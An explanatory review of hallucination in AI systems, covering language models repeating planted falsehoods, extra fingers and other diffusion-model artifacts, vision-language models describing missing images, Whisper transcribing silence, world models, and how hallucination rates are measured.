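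At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 trials and Mamba on 566. At 1.4 billion, the difference was far larger, with 648 for Pythia and 186 for Mamba. When Mamba did not repeat the falsehood, it usually gave the true answer from memory. The larger Mamba models could generally retrieve the planted lines, since they nearly always repeated a planted true statement when they had not already learned the fact. The difference between the designs also remained for facts that both models in a pair had learned.

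Without a text to read, the two largest models each answered only 3 of 200 hard factual questions correctly. Changing the architecture therefore altered how the models used a supplied text but apparently not how well they recalled facts. We would expect this if fabrication and unfaithfulness had different mechanisms. But with scores this low, a difference in recall could hardly have shown up, and the two designs differ in more than their use of attention.

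Sadi and colleagues treat repeating the planted falsehood as the error, but their prompts included examples telling the models to answer only from the text. Under that instruction, Pythia's answer of "Sydney" was right and Mamba's "Canberra" was unfaithful, so we could equally say that replacing attention made the models less faithful. Either way, the architecture changed the balance between the text and stored knowledge.

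When a model writes a longer answer, the text it follows includes what it has already written. Sadi and colleagues also studied 111 answers in which one of three chat models stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true. The models were right in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked the question again on its own, which suggests that the first error usually came from missing knowledge.

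Later errors in a response may have a different cause from the first. If a chatbot invents a birthplace for an obscure chemist and then names a school in that town, it gets the town wrong because it lacks information about the chemist, but it may name the school to stay consistent with what it has already written.

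## Where extra fingers and other image artifacts come from

Researchers have looked for the cause of extra fingers in the way a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. The mechanisms proposed for language models involve recalling a fact or following a text. They don't fit a sixth finger well, because training pictures constantly show five fingers and few prompts mention fingers.

Artifacts were still common in 2026. For *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (August 2026), 23 people looked for defects in 600 pictures generated by Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. Only 154 pictures seemed free of defects to most of the participants, and 18 of those showed people or hands. Some defects were not structural faults. Half of Imagen's pictures counted as defective largely because they looked unrealistic or like computer graphics.

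*ArtifactLens* (2026) compared the labels in five collections of generated pictures and found that hand errors were the most common type. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark that includes pictures from the newer FLUX.2, also found artifacts most often in hands and limbs. Its labelling rules classify an extra finger as a wrong count of small parts, the same category used for teeth or wheels, but an extra arm as an anatomy error. Unreadable lettering belongs to a third category.

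### From noise to a picture

During training, a real picture x₀ mixed with random noise ε becomes

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1, where the picture is untouched, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. Dividing the network's estimate of ε by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives the score.

During generation, the software removes only a little of the estimated noise at each step. Removing all of it at once would give a rough prediction of the finished picture. This prediction is vague at first and normally changes little towards the end.

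Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain what would happen if a network learned the score of its training set perfectly. That score is

s(x_t) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (√ᾱ_t · xᵢ − x_t) / (1 − ᾱ_t),

where the sum runs over all the training pictures xᵢ. Each one pulls the noisy picture towards a faded copy of itself. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x_t came from adding noise to that particular picture. As x_t gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows and its pull gets stronger, so the process ends in an exact copy.

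A perfectly trained network would therefore never add a sixth finger to a hand or draw a new hand at all. Every original picture comes from an error in the learned score. Explaining artifacts requires showing why some of these errors produce new hands with five fingers and others produce hands with six.

### Samples from the gaps in the data

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first trained a diffusion model on single numbers rather than images. The 50,000 training numbers came from three narrow clusters, normal distributions centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then drew 100 million samples from the model, and some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there were no training data.

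The true distribution almost never produces a number between 1.4 and 1.6. Even the ends of that range are 0.4 from the nearest centre, which is eight standard deviations. A normal variable lands that far out on a given side with a probability of about 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A third of the data belong to the cluster at 1 and a third to the cluster at 2, so the probability of the range is

⅓ × 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ + ⅓ × 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

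Someone drawing from the true distribution would have to repeat the experiment of 100 million draws about 24 million times to expect one such number.

Aithal and colleagues call this failure *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a region in which the data are concentrated. They trace it to the shape of the score. Once almost all the noise is gone, the true score jumps from about −190 at 1.49, a strong push down towards 1, to about +190 at 1.51, a strong push up towards 2. Neural networks have trouble learning such a sudden jump and learn a gentler slope instead. The push on a sample near 1.5 is then too weak, and the process can finish before the sample has left the gap.

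When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the true score, no samples landed between the clusters. Interpolation also became rarer when they trained on more data, and much rarer when they widened a gap by moving the third cluster from position 3 to 4.

They then trained a model on small black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square, and the third a pentagon, and any column could be empty. So no training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

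These pictures are harder to describe as interpolations. Averaging two pictures pixel by pixel gives a faint double exposure, but the model drew two distinct squares. Aithal and colleagues conclude that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. When they plotted its activations, pictures with two squares appeared between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. But their own definition requires a sample to lie between real examples in the data itself, and reducing high-dimensional activations to a plot can distort the distances between them.

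Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of 190 people's hands against a white background. It generated hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight fingers. The photographs showed hands clearly and up close, so this result can't be due to small or partly hidden hands in the training pictures, which is a common explanation for such errors. Nobody identified two real hands that a six-fingered one lay between. Aithal and colleagues argue by analogy with the two squares, and they describe mode interpolation as a potential explanation for extra fingers in large generators.

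They also built a detector that measures how much the predicted finished picture keeps changing during selected steps. It removed 95% of the faulty shape pictures while keeping 95% of the good ones. For hands, it removed 80% of the bad pictures and kept 81% of the good ones. Their labelled sample had 88 hands with five fingers and 40 with the wrong number, so filtering it would leave about 71 good hands and 8 bad ones, cutting the share of bad hands from 31% to 10%. The same signal marks both stray numbers and bad hands, which is some evidence for a common cause, but it might also mark any picture that the network models poorly.

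### How smoothness leaks probability

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, turned the idea about smoothness into a bound. For a point x at a distance δ from a region where data are dense, the model's density satisfies

p_θ(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − ½Lδ²).

Here C is the model's lowest density along the edge of the dense region, S is an upper limit on the size of the learned score (the slope of the log density), and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change from place to place. If the slope is limited and can't steepen quickly, the density can't drop suddenly, so the model must place some probability beyond the edge.

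We can try this on a single cluster with a standard deviation of 0.05, putting its edge six standard deviations from the centre. The true score has a size of 120 at the edge and changes at a rate of 400. The density 0.2 beyond the edge is e⁻³² (about 10⁻¹⁴) times its value at the edge. If a network learned a score a quarter as strong that changed a quarter as fast, the density there would be at least e⁻⁸ (about 1/3,000) times its value at the edge.

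The bound shows that a smooth score forces some leakage, but it only limits the density from below, so it can't rule out leakage from a sharp score. The evidence that a sharp score prevents leakage comes from experiments in which Bhosale and colleagues made the learned score smoother, either by penalising large weights in the network or by giving it less training data. Both changes put more samples in the gaps between clusters. On photographs of hands, differences in score error accounted for only 44% of the variation in how often hands came out wrong, so something else probably matters too.

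### Noise added during generation

Another factor is the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares two samplers that can use the same trained network. DDPM adds random noise at each step, while DDIM adds none and can skip steps to save time. On data with 25 clusters, DDIM put far more samples in the gaps between clusters than DDPM did, even when both took the same steps.

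Ashiq and colleagues prove that a sampling path without fresh noise can get stuck near the midpoint between two clusters, where the pulls toward each cluster nearly cancel. Adding noise can move the sample out of this region. Because the proof uses the exact score, they reject the view that smoothing is the only cause of interpolation.

But they also note that the two samplers should in theory produce the same distribution if the score is exact. True data almost never fall in the gaps, so with an exact score only a tiny fraction of samples could get trapped there. Common artifacts therefore still seem to require errors in the learned score, and the sampler affects how many of those errors end up in the images.

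Randomness had the opposite effect when Šekrst asked language models about the Titanic, as higher temperatures led to more wrong names. The two kinds of randomness differ because DDPM's noise is part of the correct procedure for reversing the training process, while a high temperature distorts the probabilities a language model has learned. Even so, an engineer can't assume that a setting that reduces errors in one type of model will help in the other.

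### Parts that develop separately

Kamb and Ganguli themselves explain artifacts by how much of the picture affects each pixel. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the score at a pixel can depend only on a window of pixels around it. They measured these windows in trained networks and found that the windows shrink during generation, from large early on to less than about five pixels across late in the process.

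They then worked out the best score a network could learn under this limit. Its formula is like the one for the perfect score, except that each small patch moves towards the training patch it most resembles. Neighbouring areas can follow different training pictures, which produces a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model with a perfect score function would always return one of the two. With three-by-three-pixel windows, the formula can produce an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, because it only requires each pixel to have the majority colour of the nine-pixel square around it and never compares one corner of the picture with another.

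The same process can add legs or sleeves to clothing. After Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on small pictures of clothes, some of the generated trousers had three legs and some of the tops had three sleeves. Pixels more than a short distance away have no direct effect on a leg as it forms, so nothing limits the total to two.

This explanation passed a harder test than mode interpolation did. When Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula the same starting noise as a trained network, it predicted the individual picture the network would produce, including the extra leg. Across four sets of small pictures, the formula's best match with a trained network had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They had to calibrate only the window size at each stage.

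Most large generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For one network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that could only copy training pictures. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. Even so, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) found that in SDXL, a large text-to-image model, the score at a pixel also depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially late in generation.

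Researchers disagree about why the windows are small. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites work that attributes locality mainly to correlations between pixels in the training data rather than to the network's design. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports simple experiments in which neither the data's statistics nor locality alone could explain what a model generated, and architectural details mattered a great deal.

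### Letters without spelling

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in pictures of text. Image generators often draw each letter correctly but combine the letters into nonsense.

In one experiment, every training picture showed 16 parentheses, with an even number facing left and an even number facing right. The model soon learned to draw clear parentheses, but about half of its pictures broke this rule, as expected by chance. In another experiment, each picture had four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. A transformer followed this rule in about 90% of its pictures, but almost all of those repeated combinations from the training set. Fewer than 0.5% of its pictures showed a new, correct combination.

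Lu and colleagues attribute the transformer's errors to the training process. A narrow window built into the network can't be the cause, because transformers can use the whole picture at once. When every pair of symbols is statistically independent, relating one symbol to another doesn't help the network early in training, so it learns to draw each symbol separately. They prove this for a small network learning a parity rule. In the digit experiment, the transformer began to relate the four areas only when it started to memorise whole pictures.

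These rules are harder to learn than the structure of a hand, because no pair of parentheses gives any clue about the total, whereas the position of one finger is a strong clue to where the next should be. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried 1,000 common English words and 1,000 common Chinese characters. The models again first assembled the parts into nonsense and later copied the training examples. The large generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also relied heavily on local information when drawing text.

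### Extra ways to vary

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) describes artifacts geometrically. The *local intrinsic dimension* of a picture is roughly the number of independent ways it can change slightly and still be something the model could generate. A picture of a hand can vary in pose, skin tone and lighting. If the number of fingers can vary too, the model has a degree of freedom that real hands lack.

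Sobieski and colleagues asked people to label 128 generated hands as correct or faulty. The faulty hands tended to have a higher dimension, and dimension separated them from the correct ones better than Aithal and colleagues' measure did. When they lowered the dimension during the late steps of generation, the share of faulty hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%.

This suggests that the extra dimension helps cause the faults. But according to Sobieski and colleagues' analysis, lowering it also moves samples towards the peaks of the model's distribution and away from the gaps, so mode interpolation could explain the improvement too. The method was also less reliable on SDXL. With a prompt chosen because it produced bad hands, the correction reduced the share of faulty pictures from 77.1% to 53.1%, and no single setting worked for every picture. The researchers suspect that a complicated background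 can raise the dimension of a picture even when the hand is good.

### Whether the explanations compete

These explanations mostly describe different aspects of one process, and all of them could apply to the same hand. Smoothing describes how the learned score differs from the true one, and locality is one reason it differs. The sampler affects how many errors reach the finished picture. The extra dimension describes the variations the model allows around a faulty result.

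Smoothing and locality can also produce errors independently. Aithal and colleagues' first data were single numbers, which have no separate parts, so locality can't explain the samples near 1.5. In Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics, every finished pixel exactly matches a training pixel, so the trousers can have three legs without any smoothing between training values.

A sixth finger as sharp as the other five seems more likely to come from locality, though the two distinct squares are a reason not to judge by sharpness alone. A better test would be to widen the area that affects each pixel late in generation without making the score sharper. If locality is the cause, hands should improve. Until someone separates the effects of locality and score smoothness in a large generator, we can't assume that even image artifacts have a single cause.

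*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolation is useful, such as when it produces a wanted combination of attributes that never occurred in the training data. Mixing patches likewise produces new shirts as well as shirts with three arms. If engineers removed all such mixing, the model could only copy its training set.

### Errors that look like real data

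Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample x for which q(x) < ε, where q is the density of the real data and ε is zero or vanishingly small. Bhosale and colleagues use essentially the same definition. It fits the stray numbers, but a fabricated citation seems to be the opposite case. A fabricated citation is dangerous because it looks so much like a real one, with believable authors, a suitable journal and a recent year, so a filter for unusual text would miss it.

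The two cases are formally more alike than this suggests. Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a false birthday also has zero probability under the true distribution.

An extra finger and a wrong birthday also both fit their immediate surroundings, since fingers appear next to other fingers and dates follow "was born on". Taking more of the picture into account could correct the finger, but rereading the sentence would not reveal the right birthday.

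A generated image can contain an error that never occurs in the training data and still look right to some viewers. Bhosale and colleagues trained models on pictures of chessboards, and 71% of the boards from one standard model showed illegal positions. Someone who doesn't play chess might see nothing wrong with a position that has two white kings. Conversely, a generator that matched the real world perfectly would occasionally draw a six-fingered hand, because some people have six fingers on one hand.

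Pictures can also be wrong while looking normal. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* says that earlier work on diffusion models most often used "hallucination" for a picture that doesn't match its prompt. If a user asks for peaches and gets pears, the result may be a flawless picture of pears. We could still call that picture off-support if we judged it by what is probable given the prompt. But then Apple's alert about Luke Littler was off-support too, because an accurate headline for that article would not have called him champion.

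### A viaduct with a second track

Generated images can also get facts about real places wrong. *Creating video from text*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its video generator Sora, includes a video of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland, made from a prompt that names the viaduct and describes the scenery. The real viaduct carries a single track, but the one in the video has two, and the trains run on the right, although British trains normally run on the left. One carriage also bends along its length as it rounds the curve.

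These are different kinds of error in one short video. Many railway bridges have two tracks, so a viewer who didn't know Glenfinnan would have no reason to doubt the second one. Like an invented birthday, it is a believable detail that is false of a particular thing. The bending carriage is an artifact, because no real carriage does that. The engine's second chimney is harder to classify, because a few unusual steam engines do have two.

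The prompt itself wrongly says that the viaduct crosses over the West Highland Line, when it carries the line. A video that followed the prompt literally would have shown a bridge above a railway, so someone judging the video needs one of Liu and colleagues' conflict policies to decide whether the prompt or the real place takes priority.

In another video on the page, meant to show five grey wolf pups playing, pups appear from nowhere. OpenAI acknowledges this as a weakness, especially in crowded scenes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *sora cant handle the truth*, observes that almost any small patch of such a video looks right, but nothing in the system keeps track of how many pups there are. His explanation resembles Kamb and Ganguli's account of three-legged trousers, but Sora uses a transformer, so the bias that Lu and colleagues found in training may be a better explanation.

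Text can have structural faults too. A chatbot might announce five reasons and then list six, much as an image generator adds a finger. The kinds of error therefore cut across the media:

| Kind of error | In text | In pictures and video |
|---|---|---|
| Structural fault | "Five reasons" followed by six | A carriage that bends |
| Departure from the input | The Littler alert | Pears when the prompt asks for peaches |
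| False detail about a real thing | Adam Kalai's wrong birthday | A second track on the Glenfinnan Viaduct |

Errors in the same row of the table may have different causes, but researchers could test for a shared one. If the second track has the same cause as the wrong birthday, a generator should make more such mistakes about bridges that rarely appear in its training data. Bending carriages should be about as common on famous bridges as on obscure ones. Researchers could check both predictions by generating pictures of several hundred real bridges and comparing them with photographs.

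## Models that describe images, transcribe speech or predict scenes

A model that describes a photograph, transcribes a recording or predicts the next frames of a video has evidence to work from as well as the expectations it learned in training, unlike an image generator drawing an imaginary person. Researchers can remove or alter this evidence and see whether the model's mistakes change.

### Misreading a picture or ignoring it

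*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways vision-language models go wrong. In a *language hallucination*, the model relies on stored knowledge or assumptions instead of the picture. In a *visual illusion*, it uses the picture but misreads it. Philosophers instead distinguish hallucination from illusion by whether there is a real object to misperceive.

To tell the two apart, Guan and colleagues wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, about half of which they had edited. In one image, they swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, had correctly answered a question about how far north Delaware lies without seeing a map. It gave the same answer when shown the edited map, which made the answer wrong, so the researchers classed the error as a language hallucination. If the model's wrong answer about an edited image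 differed from its earlier answer, they classed the error as a visual illusion. They classed 22% of GPT-4V's failures as language hallucinations, 46% as visual illusions and 32% as mixed or uncertain.

These percentages are hard to interpret. A model that failed to notice the edit would also repeat its answer, although its fault would be poor vision. And if the comparison covers only the "yes" or "no", the label depends on whether the edit changed the correct answer. A model that was right about the original picture and wrong about the edited one must have repeated its answer if the edit reversed the correct answer, and switched if it didn't.

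Expectations can also come from the picture itself. A photograph of a kitchen suggests a refrigerator before anyone asks a question. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, therefore separate three priors. For an image I, a question Q, a true answer A and a hallucinated answer A_hal, they define them as follows:

- *Language prior*: P(A_hal | Q) > P(A | Q)
- *Image prior*: P(A_hal | I) > P(A | I)
- *Language-image prior*: P(A_hal | I, Q) > P(A | I, Q)

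If a model always picks its most probable answer, every error it makes satisfies the last inequality, whatever the cause. So only the language and image priors can help to separate causes, and one error can involve both.

Park and colleagues tested language priors and image priors with yes-or-no questions about details that often occur together. On questions about the setting, such as the weather or the place, accuracy was 35% for language priors and 33% for image priors. About 80% of the answers were "yes", although "yes" was the correct answer to only half the questions. Both priors can evidently mislead a model, but the test doesn't show which one causes more errors in ordinary use. Their main dataset of about 156,000 examples can't show this either, because GPT-4 inserted the errors into accurate texts.

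### Taking the picture away

Some models describe images they were not given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from missing scans and skin photographs, it reported diseases more often than normal results.

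On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Some of this is chance, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in most categories than when it wasn't told. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing.

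Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that models' ungrounded answers about images come from two different failures. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds a false internal image and answers as if it had seen it. Their probes worked best on radiology questions that contain few textual clues, which is consistent with the proposal. But they labelled an answer as ungrounded if the model gave much the same answer with and without the image, which would also happen if the model used the image and the image supported the answer it would have given anyway. They present the division as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

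Models can't always guess what a picture contains from the text of a question alone. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on questions such as whether a picture contains a baseball glove. Without the image, accuracy fell almost to chance, probably because such questions contain few clues to the answer. The researchers then used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, and six of the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene seems to have suggested the object, as a baseball field would suggest a glove.

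Lan and colleagues also offered the models "unknown" as an answer. Two of them chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise obscured the picture, but never when there was no picture. Something besides missing evidence therefore affected whether they abstained.

### Three-legged birds

Counting tasks make it easier to see when a model has answered from prior knowledge rather than from the image, because prior knowledge suggests a particular number. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds and mammals with an extra leg added. When asked to count the legs, the models were right about 2% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the normal number.

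*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed the same subject with a normal and an abnormal count, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored over 97% on both. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the normal count 77% of the time. If they were just bad at counting, they would have given a wider range of wrong answers.

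Replacing the word "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name did not prompt the usual count. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by about four percentage points, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error. Warning models that some images were digitally altered helped by the same amount, and letting them reason before answering helped slightly less.

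The models' activations contained some of the evidence for the right count. When a model gave the usual count, it attended less to the parts it was supposed to count, and increasing its attention to them reduced the bias. This resembles the errors in Hu and colleagues' Scientist QA, where a model had the deciding fact but did not use it.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, devised a test for whether a model that names an object that isn't in the picture has misread the picture or relied on its prior expectations. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, describe 500 photographs. For each invented object, they covered the part of the picture that the model had attended to most when naming it, then asked for a new description.

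Some objects then disappeared from the description, such as a bowl that was really a vague, ceramic-looking area. Others stayed, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none, and the model's attention moved to another part of the picture. Wang and colleagues attribute the first group to visual uncertainty and the second to a *contextual prior*, an expectation based on what usually appears together. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common.

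They also converted the model's internal states for the attended areas into words. In the cases they attribute to a contextual prior, these words named objects that were there, but the model still wrote "microwave". It seems to have had the right information about those areas but not used it. They recommend covering the confusing area in cases of visual uncertainty, and strengthening the visual evidence as the model writes in the other cases.

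The division isn't exact. A prior may also help turn a vague shape into a bowl, because bowls are common in kitchens. And a model might still report an object after part of the picture is covered because another part is confusing too.

The model attended to the image about as much when it named invented objects as when it named real ones, which counts against the common view that object errors happen because the model attends too little to the image. This need not conflict with Alzahrani and colleagues' result, because a model can attend to a picture of a rabbit as much as usual but too little to the rabbit's ears.

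### Speech that nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes transcribes sentences that nobody said. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases in its transcripts, some of them violent. The problem was worse for speakers with longer pauses.

Silence contains no words for Whisper to mishear, so any sentence it writes there must come from its prior. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version wrote text for silence in 61.9% of tests, and for real recordings without voices in 99.9%. Filters can catch some of this text, but only in software that includes them. The study concludes that the tendency to produce it is in the model's weights.

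Developers already train speech models on recordings without speech so that the models produce no text when nobody is speaking. In the study, the existing version that wrote text over silence least often did so in only 16.7% of tests, but it also left out 58% of repeated speech. A model trained never to write "thanks for watching" over silence may also leave the phrase out when someone says it.

To avoid this, the researchers collected 40,891 of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and made recordings of them with a speech synthesiser. They trained Whisper to write each phrase when the recording contained it and to write nothing when there was no speech. The error rate on silence fell to 2.4%, and the share of actually spoken phrases that Whisper recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. However, it still produced text for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices. Whisper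 seems to have remained able to write the phrases, but to rely more on the sound when doing so.

Other researchers have tested how parts of Whisper affect the amount of text it invents. Its encoder converts sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript token by token. In the decoder, *self-attention* heads carry information from the text written so far, while *cross-attention* heads carry information from the sound. In tests reported in *Calm-Whisper* (2025), researchers played the model city noises and switched off the self-attention heads one number at a time, from 0 to 19. Switching off any one of eight reduced the invented text, by more than 30% in the case of head 1. Switching off any of the other 12 increased it.

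Whisper can also get stuck repeating a phrase. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traces these loops to cross-attention, and mainly to one head out of 640. Changing self-attention had no measurable effect on them. So two Whisper errors that researchers call hallucinations seem to depend on different components. To confirm this, someone would have to switch off each set of heads in turn and measure both errors each time.

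### Worlds that drift from reality

A *world model* predicts what a scene will look like after an action, such as moving a robot's arm or a game's joystick, so that a planning program can try out actions before taking them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, distinguish three errors:

- *Perceptual hallucination*: the model encodes the scene wrongly before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
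- *Action-marginalized hallucination*: the model predicts a believable future that hardly depends on the action.
- *Scene-diverging hallucination*: errors build up over many steps until something impossible happens, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three come from poor data coverage, meaning the model has seen too few examples of certain situations and actions. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and Atari games. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. They then trained the model further, sampling every task equally often.

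The researchers rebalanced the data separately for the part that encodes and redraws the scene and for the part that predicts what happens next. Rebalancing it for the encoding part made the redrawn images match the originals more closely, by 0.46 decibels, but hardly changed how much the predictions depended on the action. Rebalancing it for the prediction part made the predictions depend more on the action but did not improve the redrawn images. Longer predictions improved in both cases, and improved most when they rebalanced the data for both parts.

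Each change mainly fixed one error, which is close to the evidence needed to separate kinds of hallucination. Half of this result follows from the model's design, because the prediction part plays no role in redrawing an image the model has just encoded. But better encoding could have made the model more responsive to actions, and it barely did. If Hansen and Wang are right about coverage, these errors have one cause that acts through several mechanisms, just as malaria causes anaemia in several ways.

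Coverage seems to depend more on the variety of the data than on the amount. The number of frames for a task hardly predicted whether the model would fail on it, with an AUROC of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes. Hansen and Wang trained the model further on 50 recordings from each of ten new tasks, along with ten familiar ones. Before this training, the model scored 0.276 on the new tasks. The score rose to 0.362 with recordings by people, and to 0.325 with recordings that a program collected by seeking out situations where it predicted the model would fail. With recordings in which the controller did nothing, the score fell to 0.163, even though the redrawn images became much more accurate.

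The program could do this because internal signals predict the errors fairly well. One signal is how much the predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. However, the amount of motion in the scene predicted divergence about as well as these signals did. Hansen and Wang counted a prediction as divergent whenever it matched the real video less closely than a frozen copy of the last frame would, so their figures include ordinary inaccuracies as well as impossible events. They have not tested whether the results hold for larger models or real robots.

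### One description, several mechanisms

Many of these errors fit the description "the prior overrides the evidence". In probability theory, the odds between two answers a and b after seeing evidence e are

P(a | e) / P(b | e) = P(a) / P(b) × P(e | a) / P(e | b).

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a bird with three legs. Its prior favours two legs over three by 1,000 to 1, and the picture favours three by 50 to 1, so the model favours two by 20 to 1. A second model with a prior of only 40 to 1 would reach the same odds if its vision were so poor that the picture favoured three by just 2 to 1. The description fits both cases, although the first model needs a weaker prior and the second needs better vision.

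The experiments found that these models hallucinate in different ways. Whisper invented text during silence, when it had no speech to transcribe, whereas LLaVA seems to have recognised the objects in a kitchen and still mentioned a microwave that wasn't there. A world model that ignores an action has the evidence but doesn't use it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that deleting a prior, restoring lost evidence and redirecting attention address different failures. Deleting the prior can also do harm, because a model needs it to interpret an ambiguous picture.

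A shared mechanism for text and image hallucinations is still plausible, because a vision-language model contains a language model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) finds that the attention heads most involved in object errors attend more to text than to images, a tendency they inherit from the original language model. *FADE* (2026) reports, based on only ten wrong answers, that certain feed-forward layers pushed a model towards wrong answers while attention carried the visual evidence for the right ones. ReDeEP described a similar conflict when models answer from documents.

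*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) adds some causal evidence from cases where the text and the image disagreed. The researchers replaced the activity of individual attention heads with activity from a case without a conflict, and found that some heads promoted the hallucination while others counteracted it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same heads make a model depart from a written article, as in the Littler alert.

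The description does not fit the six-fingered hand. The image generator drew six fingers although its training pictures favoured five, and it had no photograph to override. If shown the picture, one of the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested might well report five fingers, because hands usually have five.

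## What one name does to measurement and mitigation

GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. These figures, from Kalai and colleagues, give three possible hallucination rates: 21% of all the questions, 25% of those the model failed to answer correctly, and 57% of those it tried to answer. A company estimating how many false statements its customers will see needs the 21% figure, while someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the 57% figure.

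The choice of denominator also affects how models compare. o4-mini, which almost never declined to answer, was wrong on 77% of all questions, nearly four times GPT-5-mini's rate. But it was wrong on 79% of the questions it attempted, less than one and a half times GPT-5-mini's 57%.

Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and reporting 0% confidence each time. A model that answered everything correctly but reported 0% confidence would get the worst possible score.

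### Summaries and stored facts

Tests of summarising and tests of general knowledge both produce hallucination rates, but the rates measure different things. Vectara, a company that makes software for answering questions from documents, asks models to summarise a private collection of articles. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* puts the collection at more than 7,700 articles, the longest about 24,000 words. A detector compares each summary with its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it flags. A program with no general knowledge would score almost perfectly if it copied out the first sentence of every article.

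The rate also depends on the detector. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both specialised detectors and language models acting as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. Suppose a detector catches 70% of unfaithful summaries but also flags 5% of faithful ones. A model that is unfaithful in 2% of its summaries would get a rate of 6.3%, and one that is unfaithful in 10% would get 11.5%. The second model makes five times as many errors, but its published rate would be less than twice as high.

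The best-known test of stored facts is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer its 6,000 questions on 42 topics without a source text. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge.

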